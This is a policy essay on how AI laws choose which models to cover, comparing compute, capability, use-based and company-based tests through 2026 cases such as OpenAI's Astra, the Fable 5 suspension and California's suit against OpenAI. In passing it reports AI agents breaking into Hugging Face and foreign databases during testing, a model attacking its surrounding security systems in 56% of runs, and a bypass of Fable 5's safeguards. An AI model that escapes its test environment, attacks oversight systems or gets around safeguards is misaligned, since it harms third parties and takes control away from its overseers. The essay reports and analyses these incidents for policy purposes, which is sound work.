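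OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* judged an earlier coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be very capable at hacking but below the High level. OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach it. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful on X, where he called it the first model that "hits 'high'", Fortune (2026) reported.

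OpenAI's approach is to apply extra protection unless a model is shown to be safe. If the company had waited for proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, it might have released the model without that protection. The precaution caused fairly little disruption in this case, since *Cyber Safety* says OpenAI expected to send only a very small part of its traffic to the weaker model, GPT-5.2.

The Critical level was much more burdensome for OpenAI. On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to the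 inference compute of the work it covered.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less output. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

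In exercises led by experts, Astra created a web page file that, when opened in a hardened browser, let it run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the published examples come from only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence, or it may have chosen to be cautious.

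The designation also affected customers. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, to get access next. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when this happens in software built on OpenAI's models, the task stops. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI adds monitors and account checks because about one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals.

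The two levels worked less well for danger inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical. OpenAI has since required monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models as capable as Sol, which it had rated High. In effect, it lowered the level of ability at which some development safeguards start.

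A capability level also doesn't measure what a model tends to do. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether models facing very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and good behaviour there may not carry over to other settings. But if the result is right, Astra was the safer model in that situation despite being more capable, and ranking the two by hacking ability would have wrongly treated it as the more dangerous one.

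### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 level covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. These levels depend on what kind of weapon the model could help someone make, whereas OpenAI's cyber levels depend largely on how much of an attack the model can carry out alone. A company can check an exploit by running it on an isolated computer, but it can't make a new biological weapon to check whether it works, so it has to rely on partial tests and expert opinion.

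Anthropic's decision in June that Mythos 5 fell just short of CB-2 was therefore hard to verify, especially because only a handful of teams took part in the expert exercises behind it. A policy of applying CB-2 unless Anthropic could rule it out might have led to a different decision on the same evidence. The amount of doubt a company tolerates can matter as much as the wording of its levels, and no common standard sets that amount across companies.

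### Executive Order 14409 and the secret benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), as the order is titled, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced hacking abilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

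The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for government access, according to Tom's Hardware.

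None of this forces a developer to submit a model, and the section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that dangerous models could escape review if major developers refuse to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks. The report suggests that legislators consider whether to require testing.

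The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that even which models it covered was unclear. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites people familiar with the matter who said the government would vet only the top American products. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that open-source models are exempt. If so, the framework isn't purely a test of capability, since an exempt model could be just as good at hacking as a covered one. The exemption would also leave open-source models unreviewed, even though mistakes with them are the hardest to correct because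 nobody can recall published weights.

There are sensible reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so a hidden benchmark avoids the problem OpenAI had with ExploitBench. Publishing the exercises might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. According to *Semafor*, the government mainly gains an early look at abilities it may need to defend against or use, and there isn't yet much of a proven safety test to hide. The think tank IAPS welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step towards managing the risks more systematically.

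But these reasons don't require secrecy about the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, compares AI review with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that needed a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks the government should likewise publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a developer needs a good test to find out whether its model can attack a power station. Even so, developers could use a written description to judge roughly whether their models would trigger a review.

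Secrecy also favours companies that have already seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A small company with a strong model has little chance to prepare for a test whose threshold it doesn't know.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

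On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government turned to export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small number of trusted partners had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the government's action as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

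Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

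If this is accurate, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was small, and officials may have had concerns they didn't put in the letter. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted or Anthropic understated the danger.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejected harmless programming tasks more often (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after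 a two-week government ban*).

A published capability threshold would not have settled this dispute. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, so a test of that model would give the same result for both. The dispute was about how badly a safeguard had to fail before the government should step in. Anthropic and several partners have since started work on a scale for such failures. It would measure how much a bypass lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. Regulators would still need to decide what score justifies taking a product away from its users.

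Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was transparent, fair and set out in law. The suspension also makes the June order look less voluntary than it is on paper, because a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's best model may feel it has little choice about early access. De Mooy similarly suggests that companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

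### The European criteria

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act sets out what the European Commission must consider when it designates a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The most direct criterion is the model's performance on benchmarks and other evaluations, which can cover how many tasks it can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how far it can act on its own and which tools it can use. The annex also lists the kinds of information a model takes in and produces, such as biological sequences.

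The annex gives no passing score and doesn't say how much each criterion counts. A model could be weak on one benchmark and still qualify because it is strong at something more dangerous. This flexibility is useful for unusual models. Developers know what the Commission will consider, but they can't use the list to predict its decision. Companies in the United States face a different uncertainty because they don't know the threshold.

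### What capability tests can miss

Developers can't test a finished model before training it, so security precautions that depend on the result may come too late for the training run. They can reduce this problem by testing the model at intervals during training. OpenAI identified Astra's possible Critical abilities nearly a month before release and tightened its controls while the work continued. A company can also assume that its next model will reach a higher level, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.3-Codex. With either approach, post-training or better tools can still add abilities after a test, so testing has to continue after release.

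A test can also miss an ability that the model has. If a model breaks into a system in only 1 of every 100 attempts on average, an evaluator who stops after 20 has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while a patient attacker can keep trying. Better instructions or tools could also raise the success rate. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety than success is of danger.

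Public benchmarks also become less useful once a model scores 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench. Evaluators can't use them to measure how much better the next model is, or to distinguish a model that can only just solve the exercises from one that can do far more. They can keep writing harder tests from recent flaws, but 20 new flaws are a small sample. Expert-led exercises are more flexible, but they are slow and expensive, and different experts may set different tasks.

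Self-assessment is a further weakness. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to select large developers and requires them to publish a safety framework, but largely leaves them to choose the capability thresholds in it. The developers also decide which abilities count as dangerous, run most of the tests and interpret the results. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its existing practices fit the Californian and European rules, with its Preparedness Framework still the foundation.

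The company can also change its policy. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the policy generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so a company could follow its own policy on fairly weak evidence. Self-assessment isn't always lenient, though. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, delayed parts of the model's release and accepted restrictions on a product it wanted to sell. But outsiders still have to trust much of the company's assessment without being able to verify it.

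Outside evaluators can check both a model's abilities and its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations took part in thousands of hours of attempts to get around Fable 5's safeguards before its release. This testing had some value, because it found no technique that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. But the Amazon report reached the government within three days of release, which shows that even extensive outside testing can't guarantee that safeguards will keep working once many more people have access to a model.

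Companies know more about their models, but government evaluators can draw on intelligence about criminals, hostile states and weak points in essential services. A company may be able to show that its model can attack a certain control system but not know how many power stations use that system. Evaluators need both kinds of information to judge how much harm an ability could do.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

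Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using three kinds of threshold for different purposes. A compute threshold selects models for closer examination and some early precautions, such as protection against theft. A capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards, or a pause if those aren't ready. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, and helps determine the capability threshold.

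Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from one plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A similar threshold for AI would directly address what worries the public, whereas a model's abilities matter only because of the harm they may lead to.

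To turn an acceptable level of risk into a capability threshold, a regulator needs a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Society decides that a new AI model may add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. The regulator should then require safeguards if the model would more than double each group's chance of success.

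The answer depends heavily on the number of groups, which nobody knows. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, the regulator could allow only a 10% increase in each group's chance, while for a single group it could allow the chance to become 11 times as high. Even a doubling is difficult to measure, and the trial with 153 beginners in a laboratory was too small to rule one out.

Koessler and colleagues would not yet let risk estimates decide whether a company may release a model, mainly because of this uncertainty. There is little data on past AI disasters, and a company that must stay below a certain risk has reason to produce a low estimate. For now, they recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They criticise companies for focusing on whether an ability could cause a disaster and giving too little attention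 to how likely that is.

The scheme still depends on the compute threshold, since a model below it may never reach the capability test. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring cheap automated tests for more models and reserving expert exercises for those that do well.

Testing also can't determine how much risk society should accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to make that decision. Companies already make it whenever they release a powerful model, usually without stating the accepted risk as a number.

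## Tests based on how a model is used

The strongest supporters of use tests want lawmakers to regulate only particular applications of AI, such as choosing job applicants or diagnosing disease, not the underlying models. This would spare researchers and small developers and cover harmful products built on models of any size. It works less well when the fault lies in the model, or when the harm happens before anyone uses the model.

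### Motors, blenders and models

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-learning company Coursera, made this case to the US Senate soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* separates technologies from applications and compares AI models to electric motors. A motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Legislators can work out what might go wrong with a blender, but this is harder for a motor because it could end up in almost anything.

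He applied the comparison to compute thresholds. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, he conceded, but either could power a dangerous medical device or a machine in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. Similarly, small and large models can both give bad medical advice.

SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for some of what their customers did. Fortune (2024) reported that Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were among its best-known opponents. Ng wrote in TIME that a motor manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with its product, and that liability for such uses would put the manufacturer in "an impossible situation".

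The comparison works well for misuse but less well for faults, because the law sometimes regulates a component when the component itself is likely to cause the harm. If a badly made motor catches fire, its manufacturer may have to pay for the damage, whether the motor was in a blender or a car. Aviation regulators approve jet engines separately from aircraft because a faulty engine is dangerous on any plane. The comparison also works less well for AI agents, which can choose many of their own steps, whereas a motor does nothing until somebody connects it to a machine and switches it on.

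LeCun, by contrast, told the New York Times that he had never believed AI systems were intrinsically dangerous, or that making them available to everyone was a mistake (Antena 3, *„Este un dezastru”. Pionierul AI care a primit „Nobelul” informaticii avertizează*). When the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, he compared the move to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). During the debate over SB 1047, he warned that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die" (The Nation, 2024).

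LeCun's view depends partly on how capable models are. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI wasn't clever enough to control humanity and would progress gradually (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If models became much more capable, he would have to reconsider, but Ng's distinction would still apply. LeCun also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. That comparison may help his opponents, because a manufacturer can't sell a passenger jet until a regulator has approved its design.

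### "AI as Normal Technology"

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains more fully how to control harm. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly and give it important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

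Regulators can strengthen this process in each industry. The essay's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise's safety problems contributed to its commercial failure, partly because regulators could revoke a licence at any time. They admit that social media turned out differently. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies had less to lose by neglecting safety.

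To counter deliberate misuse, they again argue for defences outside the model. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, which works whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Strengthening computer networks protects against both criminals and AI systems that go wrong.

The general strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. They argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. If somebody steals the model or finds a cheap way to train an equal one, a society that relied on keeping it secret will have few other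 defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor still support some regulation, including transparency requirements for developers, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Much of SB 53 consists of such measures. They oppose rules that restrict who may build or release a model when the rules are justified by a danger that many reasonable people don't believe in.

They updated the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The suspension of Fable 5 a month later arguably did all three. They also estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can gain only a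 little time.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have not done much with the time so far. Resilience requires legislators to find money and many agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a hospital that hasn't fixed its software could benefit a great deal from six months' warning before a hacking model is released. They partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders more time if it is done well.

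### Use-based laws in 2026

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and some police work, and also covers AI in products such as medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks and make human supervision possible, and deployers must provide that supervision. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, while the compute threshold is already enforceable.

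The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The ban depends on what people make with an AI system, so a developer can't escape it by training a small model.

California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, bars employers from dismissing or disciplining workers by automated decision alone and restricts automated analysis of workers' behaviour. Another new law, SB 1119, covers companion chatbots that talk to children. According to Mondaq, it requires independent child-safety audits and lets an injured child or a parent sue. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July. Before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents, so a rule about one kind of use can change the products of very large developers.

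Laws based on how a model is used are hard to draft. The business group CalChamber complained that SB 947's definitions were too broad. Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill that affected psychotherapists' work, partly because its wording was imprecise. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations may be a bad measure of danger, but its meaning is clear.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calling a whole field high-risk may be a mistake. An employer might use AI to reject applicants or only to turn scanned application forms into text, and these uses have very little in common. They also dislike laws that separate fully automated decisions from all others. Under SB 947, for example, a manager who approves every recommendation after a five-second glance may comply with the word "solely" without protecting anyone. A company could also break the law by using a better form of oversight that doesn't put a person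 in every decision.

### One purpose or many

Wang, Barocas and two co-authors explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) why rules about use were easier to write for earlier, predictive AI systems. A predictive system has one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its developer trains it on past cases with known outcomes and tests its predictions on similar cases held back from training.

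This makes the system fairly easy to regulate. Suppose a recruitment tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women in the records its developer set aside for testing. An auditor can see what the tool is for, test it on suitable cases, and get the same result as another auditor. The developer often builds the tool with the employer, so both know how it will affect people. Recruitment, lending and tenant screening raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one law can deal with all three.

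A generative model has no such single task, and its users decide what to do with it. One employer might ask it to rank applicants and another to summarise their letters, with wording the developer never tested. The same model can write children's stories, legal documents and software, where the main worries are, respectively, unsuitable content, invented court cases and security flaws. A legislator who wants one rule for all these uses can base it on little except technical features common to them, such as the model's training compute. Wang and Barocas say this produces rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

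They nevertheless recommend regulating uses in most cases. Existing rules for lawyers, lenders and employers can still apply when they use generative AI, even if no single AI law covers them all. But the developer and the deployer are now usually different companies. A developer may not know that a landlord is using its model to choose tenants, and the landlord may not know how the model works. Courts seldom hold someone liable for harm they couldn't foresee. Telephone companies, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

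A technical rule can also push developers towards other methods. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed companies turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky. A compute threshold could similarly encourage developers to get the same dangerous ability with less training.

Wang and Barocas would accept a technical rule if rules about use are impractical for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its costs. They think catastrophic harms such as engineered pandemics may justify such rules, because regulating after the harm has occurred could be too late. Even if a risk met all three conditions, regulators would still have to show that compute was a suitable measure to base the rule on.

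### Fake intimate images

Sexual images made without the subject's consent show clearly what a compute threshold can miss. The model card for Stable Diffusion version 1, an open image generator from 2022, gives its training time as 150,000 hours on A100 chips. Even if those chips had run at full speed the whole time, the total would have been:

150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

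This is about a sixtieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a six-hundredth of the American one. At a more realistic 30% of full speed, the total falls to about 5 × 10^22 operations. That is also below the lower threshold at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

A user can make images of a particular person by training the model further on photographs of them. The victim may be a schoolgirl targeted by a classmate. An hour of training on a home graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second uses at most 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a twenty-millionth of the EU threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover the model would also cover many harmless ones, including the text model with 600 million parameters in the Commission's example.

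Ng uses laws against these images as an example of good regulation, and he praised the US Senate for passing the Defiance Act in July 2024 to combat them. The harm is present and easy to recognise, so the law doesn't depend on a forecast. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to acting on speculative risks doesn't apply to such laws, as a Jotwell review of their essay points out.

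Legislators still have to decide whom to regulate. They can punish the person who makes an intimate image of a real person, but victims often don't know who did it. Websites can be required to remove the image, though others may already have copied it. Wang and Barocas suggest a third option, requiring image generators to filter out such images. They consider this a possible exception to their general rule because people can make the images immediately, cheaply and in large numbers.

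Requiring a filter regulates the generator's design, which goes further than Ng's principle normally would. The requirement would probably help most with online services, where the company controls the software. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home may be able to remove the filter, and Wang and Barocas acknowledge that existing filters have not been completely successful. The best response is probably a combination of filters, removal orders and penalties, none of which requires counting training operations.

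### Beyond the deployer's control

Deployers can control much of the setting in which they use a model. A hospital, for example, can have a doctor check every diagnosis. But it can't retrain the developer's model to stop inventing drug interactions, and it may not learn that the developer has changed the model. If the law binds only deployers, the hospital has to pay for checking or stop using the model. That may be acceptable for one hospital, but if thousands of deployers are checking for the same fault, it would be much cheaper for the developer to fix it.

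Under American product law, the supplier of a component is generally liable if the component was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. This rule works for a motor, which a mechanic can remove and test. Wang and Barocas point out that once a company has fine-tuned a model, nobody can separate the original from the changes in this way. The AI Act addresses part of the problem by treating a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, though courts may still need to determine which changes caused the harm.

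Open weights pose another problem, because a law about use is hard to enforce against someone who runs a model on a private computer. No regulator sees what that person does, and the developer can't monitor the requests or close the account. Ng would impose stricter rules on applications as they reach more people, which suits a chatbot with 100 million users but not a model that a terrorist downloads and uses alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on DNA screening and network security to stop the terrorist. These measures could work well if governments pay for them, although neither is a rule about how people use AI.

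Penalties are also of little use after a sufficiently large disaster. A use-based law can act beforehand if the use is visible, as when a regulator licenses a medical device, but people who plan mass murder don't apply for a licence. Ng's main answer is that such disasters are extremely unlikely. He gives a hypothetical calculation of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century:

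1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than one in 1,000.
2. Other leading systems fail to detect or stop it: less than one in 100.
3. It gains the means to kill everyone: less than one in 100.

Multiplying these gives less than one in 10 million. The method is reasonable only if each estimate assumes the earlier steps have already happened. A system able to deceive its own developer might well deceive other systems, and would be more likely to gain access to weapons. If the last two chances were each one in ten, the result would be one in 100,000. Ng calls his assumptions debatable, and nobody has good data for any of the three steps. The calculation also leaves out disasters that kill thousands of people, which are probably much more likely and would still cause more harm than most companies could compensate for.

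### Harm before there is a deployer

Ng's statement describes a model still being tested in a company's data centre as "essentially a piece of math". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of this kind. The tests involved no product, customer or deployer, so a law covering only finished applications would not have applied.

The incident also fits badly with a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings. OpenAI's agents did real damage while trying to score well on a test, although investigators haven't established how their training contributed. The summer's incidents did not persuade LeCun. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he did not fear extinction, but the concern these incidents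 raise is much smaller than that.

Supporters of use tests can reasonably reply that running agents on hacking tasks is itself a use of a model, with the developer as the user. Legislators could regulate that activity directly, for example by requiring secure isolation whenever anyone tests a model's ability to attack computers. Such a rule would cover a small model with dangerous tools but not a huge one that only translates poetry. But it would bind developers while they are still building the technology, so supporters who adopt it give up the idea that the law should apply only once there is an application.

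### California's suit against OpenAI

The other reply is that existing law already binds developers. In early 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued advice reminding companies that state law applies to those who develop AI as well as those who sell or use it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). That September he listed antitrust, consumer protection and criminal law among the tools he could use (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025). Criminal law may be the least useful for a break-in like OpenAI's, because computer-crime laws usually require intent and nobody at the company meant to attack anyone.

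Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first state lawsuit over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state's two main claims are that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tested its models and that it created a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with the public's rights, such as blocking a road. California says OpenAI disrupted local organisations and services and so interfered with people's use of their property.

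The complaint goes beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information and gained administrator access to important systems at OpenAI. The state wants money and a court order to make OpenAI test its models safely. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

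Neither claim depends on training compute, a capability score or the existence of a deployer. If California wins, general law will have applied to a developer's internal experiments, for which SB 53 did not even require a report. The investigation has already revealed a figure that OpenAI had not published.

But both claims have limits that a law written for AI could avoid. The consumer claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a company that made no promises about safe testing might be harder to sue. This could even encourage companies to say less about safety. The nuisance claim requires interference with the public, which a state might struggle to show if an agent escaped its test environment but damaged only its developer's machines. The suit also came four months after the attack, and California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

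Other lawsuits concern products already in use. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others, Reuters reports. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so those cases fit Ng's principle well.

California's officials don't seem to think lawsuits are enough, since the governor's expert panel recommended new safety rules in the same week. CalMatters notes that the panel's report covers only catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, job losses and children's mental health, which are mostly the subjects of the state's use-based laws. OpenAI may still argue that testing software is not a public nuisance. If the court agreed and also rejected the consumer claim, California would need new legislation to control how developers run such tests.

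## Tests based on the developer, and tests in combination

OpenAI's July tests involved no customers, and the research model mainly responsible for the break-in may have been too small to meet California's compute threshold. A law that applied to the company as a whole could still have covered those tests. Some laws and proposals determine which companies are covered by their revenue, spending or number of staff, often in combination with training compute. In November 2026, California's officials proposed another measure, the share of a company's compute that AI systems use to do AI research.

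### Supervising the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should mainly target the large companies at the frontier, not particular models or uses. Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined the White House science office around the time the paper came out and now works at OpenAI. Ramakrishnan is the legal scholar who later wrote about strict liability. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. They offer the $1 billion figure as an example and say that legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

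Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is a comparison between banks and drug companies. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each drug separately. A bank can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one by managing itself badly, so regulators supervise the bank. They think an AI company is more like a bank, because many of the dangers come from how the company behaves rather than from any one model. For example, it might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

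Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that acts skilfully on its own but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. An evaluator who tested each model alone might miss the danger. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

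The attack on Hugging Face a year later fits this argument well, because much of what went wrong was in how OpenAI ran its tests. A duty to run tests securely would have applied to OpenAI regardless of the research model's size.

Company-level duties also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring a company to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, along with any risky decisions it has made since its last disclosure. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to report on all the Claude models it released in 2026, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. A company would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would not determine whether the law applied to it.

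Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally critical of laws based on use, such as HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required companies to assess the impact of AI systems that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. They think the bill's wording could have covered a business that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

They argue that a spending threshold should need fewer changes than a compute threshold because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. The group probably does change more slowly, but the dollar amount can still go out of date. A company that spends $125 million this year and doubles its budget annually will reach $1 billion in three years, perhaps without getting any closer to the leaders.

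The Trump administration is considering a related design, according to *Lawfare*: a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which is an industry body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. In the version *Lawfare* describes, the rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. Someone would still have to choose a threshold for deciding which companies are frontier developers.

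### Three hard cases

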